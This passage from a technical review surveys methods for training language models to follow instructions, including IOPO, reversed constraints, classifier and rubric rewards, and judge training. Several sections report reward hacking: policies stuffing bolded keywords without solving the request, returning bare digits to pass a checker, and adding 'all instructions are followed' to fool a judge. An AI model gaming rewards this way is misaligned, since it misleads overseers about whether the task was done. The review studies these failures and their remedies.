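Training on output margins alone is ordinary DPO with the paired data. Switching to that data raised the average score by 1.3 points for Qwen2 and 1.1 for Llama, and the full IOPO loss added another 1.5 and 1.4. IOPO's lead over the DPO baseline was largest on IFEval, where the paired data accounts for 6.4 of the 6.7 points for Llama and just over half of the lead for Qwen2. The 6.7-point lead also overstates Llama's improvement over the original model, because supervised fine-tuning and the DPO baseline had both lowered its IFEval score.

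Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to modelling input preferences. The algebra rules out an extra training signal from those preferences, but the pooled sigmoid could be responsible, especially if many groups contain a crossed pairing that isn't wrong. The gain could also come from the amount of text in each update. An IOPO item contains four pairings and a DPO item two, so at equal batch sizes each IOPO update uses twice as much text. Differences of about 1.5 points may also partly reflect chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread between training runs. On TRACE's single-constraint test of 200 instructions, IOPO's 3-point lead over DPO for Qwen2 amounts to six instructions.

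They also tried a simpler version that drops Π₂ and uses 2a − b − c. It scored only 0.48 points below full IOPO on average, although it allows the shortcut again. If a model ignores the instruction, a equals c and the expression becomes a − b, which the model can increase by always favouring y₁. Blocking the shortcut may matter less here because both models had already been through extensive instruction tuning. The simpler version needs about 1.5 times as much memory as DPO. Full IOPO needs twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train, compared with 26 for DPO.

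### Reversing constraints to fit a response

IOPO requires a perfect response to each instruction, which becomes hard to obtain as constraints accumulate. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the instruction to fit an imperfect response. A judge model checks the response against every constraint, and another prompt turns each constraint the response missed into its opposite. For example, a limit of fewer than 200 words becomes a minimum of 200.

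Suppose an instruction has six constraints, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. Ordinary scoring ranks the first higher, four to three, but training on this pair could teach the model to avoid E and F, because only the rejected response meets them. If the instruction is changed to reverse E and F, the first response meets all six constraints and the second meets only D, so the gap grows from one constraint to five.

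Huang and colleagues then do the same for the second response by reversing A, B and C. This produces two instructions and two responses, with each response preferred under one instruction and rejected under the other. IOPO uses the same arrangement, but here the two instructions directly contradict each other wherever the responses differ. If the judging and the reversals are accurate, each response is therefore wrong for the instruction under which it is rejected.

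The loss is ordinary DPO, except that it reduces each pair's margin by 0.05 for every constraint on which the two responses differ, so pairs that differ on more constraints must reach larger margins. Huang and colleagues compared the method with DPO on SysBench, which tests standing instructions over five turns of conversation, and on Multi-IF, a three-turn extension of IFEval.

| Model and training | SysBench | Multi-IF |
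|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reversed constraints, plain DPO loss | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full method | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | 63.9 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DPO | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, full method | 77.8 | 78.2 |

The third row best shows the effect of the paired data, because it differs from the DPO baseline only in its data. The paired data accounts for well over half of the improvement on both benchmarks. The full method with 5,000 pairs completely satisfied 70.9% of SysBench instructions, compared with 66.8% for DPO with 20,000 pairs, so the amount of data doesn't explain the result. Gains were smaller for Qwen-2.5-72B, at 1.1 points on SysBench and 2.3 on Multi-IF.

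One experiment suggests that the smallest differences don't make the best training data. Huang and colleagues trained models on 5,000 pairs whose responses differed on one constraint, on two, or on at least three. The models completely followed 67.7%, 70.3% and 69.9% of SysBench instructions, respectively. They suggest that larger differences make the training data less sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If two responses differ on a single constraint, one wrong judgement reverses the label, but if they differ on five, the preferred response would still be better on most of them. Small differences may still be useful when a program can check them exactly, as it can with a word limit.

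Reversal can introduce mistakes. In a manual check of 500 constraints, 85.2% of the reversals were correct and another 4.0% were usable, while 8.4% were unacceptable and 2.4% of the constraints had no sensible opposite. A typical bad reversal turned "must end with an exclamation mark" into "must end with a period", so a response ending in a question mark would fail both. Some reversals also produce instructions that no user would give, such as keeping the topic vague so that users don't understand the rating criteria. This doesn't seem to have damaged the models' other abilities, at least on tests of mathematics, coding and general Chinese-language requests.

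### Contrastive instruction tuning

A model should respond differently when the meaning of an instruction changes, but not when only the wording does. Yan and colleagues worked on the second half of this. They took examples from 25 FLAN datasets and gave each one a reworded instruction, for a total of 52,000 examples and 104,000 instructions. They then trained Alpaca on the ordinary loss plus a contrastive one:

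L = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the same example with its original and reworded instructions. Each s⁻ is the similarity to an example with the same instruction but a different input and output. The parameter τ, set to 0.05, controls how sharply the loss separates the two kinds of similarity. The loss trains the model to represent an example similarly when its instruction is reworded and to distinguish it from examples with different inputs.

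Yan and colleagues tested the model on ten datasets it had trained on, with instructions it hadn't seen. Some of the instructions contained misspellings, substituted words or random characters. They report an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary training on the same data. The gain was largest for substituted words, where accuracy rose from 63.1% to 67.5%, and was 1.5 points for full paraphrases.

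This makes a model more consistent across wordings, but it could do so by weakening the influence of the instruction. The contrastive loss never compares two instructions with different meanings on the same input. A representation that left out the instruction entirely would be identical for both wordings and still differ between inputs, so the contrastive part of the loss would be low. The tests can't detect this because they change only the wording and use familiar tasks. Adding negatives that keep the input but change a constraint in the instruction would fix this, and would work well with the pairs that IOPO uses.

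### Measuring how much an instruction matters

These methods create pairs in which the instruction matters. Existing training data could also be filtered for examples where it already does. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, propose a measure for this. A language model reads the input, without the output, and writes K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for it. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, then calculates how probable the output is under each instruction:

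TSS = log P(output | instruction, input) − log [(1/K) Σₖ P(output | instructionₖ, input)]

Suppose an output has probability 0.02 under its own instruction and 0.02, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001 under four alternative instructions. The last four probabilities average 0.008, so the output is 2.5 times as likely under its own instruction and the score is log 2.5, or 0.92. If the output were equally likely under all five instructions, the score would be zero. The average score over a dataset estimates how much a model can lower its loss by reading the instruction.

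Almost any instruction would look important when compared with unrelated alternatives. A second version, TSS++, therefore scores the true instruction only against the alternatives that make the output most probable. This part of the score is essentially the log-probability of the correct answer in an instruction-selection item with hard distractors. TSS++ adds a term for how probable the output is under the true instruction, as a rough measure of quality.

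Kadasi and colleagues used both scores to choose or weight training data for three models of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters, on three instruction datasets. They added up each model's scores on four general benchmarks, such as MMLU. With 5% of the data, the best strategy always used TSS or TSS++ and beat random selection in eight of nine cases, but the average gain was only 0.7 points in total score, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. The largest gain they highlight came from a Llama model trained on 45% of the Alpaca data, where using TSS++ gave a total score of 147.3, compared with 141.2 for random selection.

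Even the small average gain is probably an overestimate. Kadasi and colleagues compare random selection with the best of several strategies in each case, and the best of several noisy results will often be higher by chance. Five of the eight wins at 5% also came from versions that weight examples. As the paper describes them, these versions train on the whole dataset, which would give them more data than the random baseline.

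None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model follows varied instructions, so the results don't show that high-scoring examples make models use instructions more. The score might be more useful for building meta-tasks. If an output is nearly as probable under a distractor as under its own instruction, the distractor may well be another correct answer. A developer could then remove the distractor or have someone check it before training.

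## Yes-or-no judgements of compliance as a reward

In the instruction binary task, a model answers yes or no to whether an instruction leads to an output. Several recent methods ask a separate judge almost the same question during reinforcement learning, whether a response satisfies a constraint, and use the answer as a reward. Models trained this way satisfy more constraints, including some kinds they were not trained on. But when the reward depends only on the constraints, models learn to write responses that satisfy all of them without answering the request.

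### Making labels from the instructions

Ren, He and colleagues built a judge of this kind without human labels in *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), and revised the method two months later in *Instructions are all you need* (2025). They started with 3,000 simple instructions and had GPT-4o propose constraints for each. They then added the constraints one at a time, up to five, and had a model respond to each version.

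Here, oₖ is the response to the version of the instruction with the first k constraints. Ren and colleagues label oₖ as satisfying constraint k and oₖ₋₁ as violating it, because the constraint is in the instruction for oₖ but not in the one for oₖ₋₁. These are pseudo-labels, because nobody checks them against the responses.

Suppose the request is to describe a visit to a museum. The constraints, in order, are to write for a six-year-old, use a cheerful tone and include a character who gets lost.

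| Response | Constraints in its instruction | Constraint to judge | Pseudo-label | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o₀ | None | Six-year-old reader | No | No |
| o₁ | Reader | Six-year-old reader | Yes | Yes |
| o₁ | Reader | Cheerful tone | No | Yes |
| o₂ | Reader, tone | Cheerful tone | Yes | Yes |
| o₂ | Reader, tone | Lost character | No | No |
| o₃ | Reader, tone, lost character | Lost character | Yes | Yes |

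The third label is wrong because writing for small children is usually cheerful anyway, so o₁ meets the second constraint by chance.

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as classifiers. The classifier reads one response and one constraint and gives a probability f that the response complies. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy:

L = −Σₖ [log f(oₖ, cₖ) + log(1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ))]

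Wrong labels like the one in the table do limited harm. Suppose every response written with a constraint meets it, and a share ε of those written without it do too. Then a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of the compliant responses are labelled "yes", and the classifier minimises its loss by giving compliant responses that fraction as their score. If ε is 0.2, the score is 0.83. If ε is 0.8, which may be realistic for cheerfulness in children's writing, the score is 0.56. Responses that break the constraint still score zero, so compliant responses still rank higher, but the constraint has less weight in the reward. The opposite mistake is worse, because if o₂ isn't cheerful despite its instruction, the classifier learns from its "yes" label to accept a violation.

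The design also prevents a classifier from doing well while ignoring the constraint. In the example, o₁ and o₂ each appear once with "yes" and once with "no", so a classifier that looked only at the response could match at most four of the six labels. With five constraints, it could match at most six of ten. The actual classifier reached 85.3% on held-out data, so it probably uses the constraint.

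Training on human labels instead raised this accuracy only to 86.1%. In another check, three people ranked five responses to each of 50 instructions by how well they met the instruction's constraints. Their rankings closely matched the intended order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, the annotators had to produce a complete ranking, so they could place o₂ above o₁ for being more cheerful even if both were cheerful enough. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) also makes negative examples by leaving out a constraint, but adds others by having a model minimally edit a compliant response to break the constraint. If the edit works, the response can't comply by chance.

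### From judgements to a reward

During reinforcement learning, a program checks the constraints that have an explicit rule and gives each a score of 0 or 1. The classifier scores the rest. The division isn't strict, since one of Ren and colleagues' examples for the classifier is a 25-word limit, which a program could check exactly. The reward is the average over all k constraints:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k

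If a description of the museum visit scores 0.9 for its reader, 0.5 for its tone and 0.7 for its lost character, its reward is the mean, 0.7. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several responses to each instruction. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If five responses have rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 0.10. The response with 0.7 then gets an advantage of about +0.6, and the one with 0.5 gets about −1.4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

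In the instruction binary task, the model that answers yes or no also writes the replies, so learning to judge changes the weights it writes with. When the judgement is used as a reward, a separate model judges, and the policy learns only from the score, a single number that doesn't identify which constraint it missed. The policy never sees the question about compliance. It improves by trying different responses and repeating what scored well.

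The policy therefore gets no practice at answering "yes" or choosing a letter. Such practice was the main alternative explanation for the meta-task results on dialogue. However, the policy may instead learn to write whatever the judge accepts. Because Ren and colleagues' classifier sees only the response and one constraint, the reward does not depend on whether the text is about a museum.

### Results on trained-for and other benchmarks

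Ren and colleagues trained eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, adding mathematics and science problems to preserve general ability. They tested the models on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable constraint, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. They count IFEval and FollowBench, which progressively adds constraints, as close to the training data. The other benchmarks in the table contain different constraints. AgentIF has long instructions for AI agents, MultiChallenge has multi-turn conversations, and WritingBench covers many kinds of writing.

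| Model | IFEval | FollowBench | AgentIF | MultiChallenge | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.6 → 65.2 | 34.6 → 39.0 | 42.8 → 48.2 | 12.0 → 13.3 | 4.5 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9 → 78.9 | 55.1 → 57.5 | 54.2 → 56.7 | 15.2 → 15.6 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 → 71.7 | 41.7 → 49.1 | 47.2 → 46.9 | 13.9 → 16.3 | 5.3 → 5.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9 → 83.7 | 51.2 → 57.6 | 54.5 → 57.0 | 17.2 → 26.8 | 6.0 → 6.4 |
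| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 60.4 → 63.8 | 57.4 → 63.5 | 21.4 → 28.7 | 7.6 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4 → 85.0 | 65.1 → 66.8 | 64.9 → 66.9 | 17.3 → 21.3 | 5.5 → 5.6 |

Across the eight models, the average gain was 10.1 points on IFEval but only 2.8 on AgentIF and 3.6 on MultiChallenge. The gain on IFEval was larger partly because some rule-checked training constraints, such as highlighting sections in markdown, are also in IFEval. MultiChallenge has only 273 conversations, so Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 0.4 points is about one conversation. The gains of 7 to 10 points for two of the reasoning models are much more convincing.

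Some results changed between the two papers. In the August version, Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.9 on IFEval but fell from 55.1 to 52.7 on FollowBench. That version included a preparatory stage of fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which had already lowered the FollowBench score to 49.4. The untrained model's reported score on CFBench, another constraint benchmark, rose from 38 in August to 47 in October. That 9-point change is larger than the 5-point CFBench gain from training reported in October, so small differences here deserve caution.

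An example from Ren and colleagues suggests that training improved execution more than understanding. The task was to write a poem about a cat, with a title in double angle brackets, fewer than 13 sentences and no commas. Before training, the model mentioned all three requirements in its written reasoning, but its poem met none of them. After training, its poem met all three. GPT-4.1 also rated the trained models' reasoning on IFEval and CFBench as more consistent with their answers.

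### The ablations

Ren and colleagues removed parts of the method for Distill-Qwen-7B. Collie, in the last column, tests precise constraints on words, sentences and paragraphs.

| Version | IFEval | FollowBench | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.7 | 41.7 | 25.2 |
| Full method | 71.7 | 49.1 | 27.0 |
| No rule checks, classifier only | 67.5 | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| Classifier gives only 0 or 1 | 69.9 | 47.1 | 26.9 |
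| Only the full multi-constraint instructions | 67.7 | 45.5 | 25.1 |

Training with the classifier alone lowered the policy's score on Collie by five points, likely because a neural classifier is unreliable at counting and the policy learned from its mistakes. The versions with fewer constraints helped on all three benchmarks, probably because easier instructions give the policy more successes to learn from.

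Ren and colleagues report no ablation with rule checks and no classifier, so it's unclear how much of the gains came from the pseudo-labels and how much from ordinary programmatic checks. They did try replacing the classifier with other judges. With a judge trained to rank pairs of responses, the policy scored 39.4 on FollowBench, below the untrained model. Training to rank had a similar weakness in Feng and colleagues' work on matching replies to dialogues. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, was a better judge and produced a better policy, which scored 72.5 on IFEval and 51.1 on FollowBench. But it took 37 seconds to score a group of responses, compared with 0.3 seconds for the classifier.

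### Unfamiliar constraints

If a program can check every constraint, no learned judge is necessary. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this training transfers to constraints the model was not trained on. It introduces IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that combine real user requests with 58 new constraints. One constraint requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another requires the model to write two statements for every question.

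Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. The gap between the scores alone is weak evidence for this, because they also chose the new constraints to be difficult.

A training experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a model on the same kinds of constraints as the test but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the test's range. A model that had learned what "at most N sentences" means would need less practice with particular values of N, although it might still need practice at being brief. Training on a wider range that included the test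 values worked about as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

For the main experiments, they wrote 29 new training constraints and combined them with those from IFEval. Several choices affected transfer to IFBench:

- **More constraints per instruction.** Training on up to five or six at once generalised better than training on fewer, although IFBench prompts have at most two.
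- **More variety.** A larger and more varied set of training constraints helped. Adding the IFEval types improved IFEval scores but had much less effect on IFBench.
- **Starting from a base model.** Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7 on IFBench when training began from the base model and encouraged reasoning before the answer, against 45.9 from the instruction-tuned version. But the first model won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, so it was of little use for general requests.

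They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and constraints. Starting from a model already trained with DPO, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval, ten points more than further DPO. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO scored 29.3, a difference of four prompts, so most of GRPO's advantage was on familiar constraints. Starting from an earlier checkpoint, before any DPO, GRPO led by 3.4 points on IFBench.

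### Meeting the constraints and missing the request

The strongest rule-checked training in these experiments also made the answers worse. The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rule-checked reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rule-checked reward and quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

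In one case, the request was to find a flower shop's most profitable price, with constraints on length, keywords and highlighted text. The trained model repeated the required keywords in bold and never solved the problem. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model. Responses that earned any reward from the checks gained another point if their quality score was above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but preserved less than 5 of the 19 points gained on IFBench. They stopped this run after 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

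Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(response | request, constraints) ∝ P(constraints | request, response) × P(response | request)

The first factor on the right is a judgement of compliance, and the second measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. A compliance reward covers only the first. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with rule-checked rewards. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0 to 44.9, but answer quality, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

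Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet makes it impossible to write a good summary. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts whose constraints the original model had already met. Better compliant answers to those prompts were clearly possible, since the original model had written them, but the trained models no longer did.

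Much larger models have the same problem. Yoon and colleagues found that frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers to IFBench requests. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which earned full marks from the checker. Its answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.3 for quality.

Rewarding the missing factor directly didn't work either. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable, and its quality score fell from 4.0 to 1.9. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, instead rewards responses whose average log-probability per token, given the request alone, falls between two limits. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one without them, and the averages for these two responses set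 the lower and upper limits. During training, a response that passes at least one check earns a bonus of 0.1 if it falls between the limits. A response above the upper limit gets no reward, and one below the lower limit keeps its ordinary reward without the bonus. The bonus is small, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify it when all the responses in a group pass the same checks.

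CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6, less than half the gain from rule checks alone, and kept quality at 4.6. It also transferred better to three benchmarks with broader criteria, where it beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while rule-checked training beat them in only 14. Practice on checkable constraints can make a model worse at following instructions in general. Rule-checked training lowered the smallest model's pass rate on complex instructions written by experts from 18.1% to 12.4%, while CALIF raised it to 19.3%.

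*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard, in which a response earns a reward only if it passes the program's check and a judge finds that it genuinely addresses the request. The judge was needed because training with the program alone had led the model to find ways around the task.

### Judging against written criteria

A reward can be based on a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt that covers the content of the answer as well as its form. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by experts and trained a language model to judge whether responses meet each criterion. Training on human verdicts raised the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.515 to 0.728. Training Llama 4 Maverick with rewards from this judge raised its pass rate on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1% and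 its MultiChallenge score from 37.4 to 40.3.

In early experiments, the policy also learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against incomplete responses, and report that this solved the problem.

One study found that an all-or-nothing reward, given only when a response meets every criterion, worked better than a reward based on the share of criteria met, with a pass rate of 58.1% compared with 53.6%. Ren and colleagues found the reverse with QwQ-32B as the judge. Scoring each constraint separately gave 72.5 on IFEval, compared with 69.9 for a single verdict on the whole instruction.

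The policy's starting ability may explain the disagreement. Suppose an instruction has five constraints and the policy meets each one independently 60% of the time. It then meets all five only 8% of the time, and in two thirds of groups of five responses, every response fails. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all responses in those groups get the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If the policy meets each constraint 90% of the time, 92% of groups contain both successes and failures. Llama 4 Maverick is far larger than Ren and colleagues' models and already passed half of AdvancedIF. An all-or-nothing reward also gives no credit for meeting easy criteria when the response misses a hard one. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses this kind of reward for instructions with two to six constraints.

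A plain average of the judgements can also give the wrong reward. For example, a requirement that applies only when the input is a complaint shouldn't affect the reward for other inputs. *LsrIF* (2026) therefore combines the judgements according to the instruction's logical structure, leaving out requirements that don't apply and reducing the credit for later steps when earlier ones fail.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report the largest transfer gains from rubric rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria, and used the share of criteria met as the reward. On held-out prompts, this share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost equal to that of a model about 60 times larger without this training.

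| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, remembering earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |

The improvement in longer conversations is notable because all the training prompts were single requests. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns. The results come from one training run. The researchers work for Surge AI, the company that supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics, which makes that benchmark less independent of their training data than it seems. The gain was larger on MultiChallenge, which doesn't have this problem.

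Expert rubrics are expensive, and Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, generate theirs automatically. Each task is to write a document from an outline, with constraints attached to individual sections. Some constraints specify what a section must discuss, so a well-formatted response with little content earns almost no reward. They report much less reward hacking than with Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraints. Training on those constraints also lowered performance on AdvancedIF, while training on LIFT did not. This is a weaker result than Mehta and colleagues' gain, but it required no expert-written rubrics.

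## Whether learning to judge improves performance

Meta-tasks help only if skill at judging instructions and outputs carries over to producing outputs. The best evidence of such transfer comes from mathematics. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. The few comparable experiments in instruction following show smaller and less consistent benefits.

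### Reasons for and against transfer

A language model uses the same weights to judge and to write. To tell whether a reply begins with a required phrase, it needs some internal representation of that requirement, which could also help it write such a reply. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also check its draft, so if it gets better at noticing a missing keyword or a wrong step, it can fix the mistake before giving its final answer. The dialogue models of Gupta and colleagues answered immediately, so they had no draft to check.

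In mathematics, judging an answer often means solving the problem. Suppose a judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability s, and accepts a proposed answer only if the two agree. It then accepts a right answer with probability s. It accepts a wrong one only if it has made the same mistake, with probability m. If half the proposed answers are right, the judge's accuracy is

½s + ½(1 − m)

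With s at 0.4 and m at 0.1, this is 65%. If s rises to 0.5 and m stays the same, it is 70%. Rewarding correct verdicts therefore partly rewards solving, even if the model is never rewarded for its own answers.

On the other hand, judging may be a separate skill. Language models can often recognise a correct answer that they fail to produce, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how this gap develops. They fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each stated in ten ways. The models learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers. During further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. When new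 training sentences changed an answer, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score about half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. These experiments show that a model can be good at judging answers it can't produce. None of them trained models to judge, so they don't show whether such training would improve recall.

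How much learning to judge helps depends on the task. Recognising the right score helps little if the model never generates it as a candidate, but a model that detects a forbidden comma in its poem can delete it.

The two skills may also compete for capacity, as they may have done in DIAL-BART0.

### Models trained only to judge mathematics answers

Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. During judge training, the model attempts a batch of problems, and a program compares each answer with a reference answer. The model is then given a problem along with one of its own answers, reasons about it and judges whether the answer is correct. It is rewarded only if its judgment is right. The comparison models trained on the same problems, also for 1,000 steps, but were rewarded for solving them.

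Most of a model's answers may be wrong early in training and right later, so a judge could often earn the reward by repeating the more common verdict. Chen and colleagues prevented this by including equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch. They also left out problems on which every attempt had failed. But they don't describe balancing the labels within each problem, so a model could still earn some reward by rejecting answers to problems that look difficult, much as it could exploit uneven labels within a dataset in the instruction binary task.

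The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and average answer length, including reasoning. The last column shows accuracy at judging solutions written by another model.

| Model | Training | Solving accuracy | Tokens per answer | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | Not reported | Not reported | 45.6 |
| 1.5B | To solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| 1.5B | To judge | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
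| 3B | None | Not reported | Not reported | 59.8 |
| 3B | To solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| 3B | To judge | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7B | None | Not reported | Not reported | 64.5 |
| 7B | To solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| 7B | To judge | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

Judge training matched solver training on average at all three model sizes. At 7B, the judge-trained model did better on MATH500 (74.7 against 70.9) but worse on AIME 2025 (11.7 against 18.1), a competition with only 30 problems. Solver training did not reliably improve judging. It made almost no difference at 1.5B and lowered judging accuracy at 3B, but at 7B it helped nearly as much as judge training.

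Both groups learned from the reference answers. When a judge learns that "42" is correct, it learns the answer to the problem. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn about as much from correct-answer labels by judging as by solving, but not that it can improve by judging its own work without outside information.

Solver training was also a weak baseline, at least for the smallest model. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues sampled many answers from each 1.5B model and took the most common one.

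| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 23.4 | 25.8 |
| Minerva | 14.3 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Solver training added only one or two points on the first three benchmarks and led to one fewer correct answer on the fourth. Judge training added two to three points on the first three, which is better but still small. The result would be more impressive if solver training had greatly improved the models and judge training had matched it.

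Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter answers to better checking, because a model that can detect errors can avoid needless rechecking. They tested this by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asking the models to continue from there. The judge-trained model reached the right answer more often than the untrained and solver-trained models. This is good evidence that practice at judging can help a model correct its own draft. The evidence about length is weaker, because solver training may have made answers longer. Without average lengths for the untrained models, it's hard to tell how much judge training shortened answers.

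A larger experiment reproduced the match in accuracy but not the saving in tokens. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 113,000 mathematics problems. Their judge read solutions from two models, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, so it couldn't succeed by recognising difficult problems. They also tested the models on IFEval, although none of the reinforcement learning data was about following instructions.

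| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, average | Tokens per mathematics answer | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 22,600 | 80.6 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 23,400 | 79.9 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 22,400 | 85.9 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 14,800 | 86.4 |
| Both mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 16,400 | 80.4 |

Duo and colleagues found that training a model only to judge raised its mathematics accuracy almost as much as training it only to solve problems, and took 145 steps instead of 250. They conclude that better judging doesn't reliably lead to better generation, because training on judging alone fell well short of training on judging and then solving. But training on solving alone also fell well short, so their results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues.

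### Training on both skills

Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of combining training on judging with training on solving. Alternating between them worked best, with average accuracies of 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 from the smallest model to the largest. Judging for 400 steps and then solving for 600 gave 21.6, 29.1 and 38.7, about the same as judging alone. By contrast, adding a solving stage after judging raised accuracy by 3.9 points in Duo and colleagues' larger model. The reason for this difference isn't clear, since the experiments used different models, data and schedules.

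Mixing both tasks within each step was the least effective of the three methods. It scored 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2, and the 7B result is below the 38.9 for solving alone. Duo and colleagues found that replacing the judging stage with a mixed one hardly affected mathematics but lowered the IFEval score by 6.0 points and a coding score by 7.5. They suggest that the two objectives interfere with each other.

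This matters for meta-tasks because Gupta and colleagues put them in the same training file as the ordinary tasks. Interference could be weaker in supervised training, where every example has a fixed correct output. Still, a developer could easily compare training on a mixed file with training on the meta-tasks first and the ordinary tasks second.

### Verdicts and explanations

A "yes" or "no" gives little information about what is wrong with an output. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a judge to explain mistakes as well as give verdicts. They started with Qwen3-8B, which often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution but does better when it can compare the solution with a reference. They trained the model to give the same feedback without the reference as it gives with one, and also rewarded it for correct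 verdicts.

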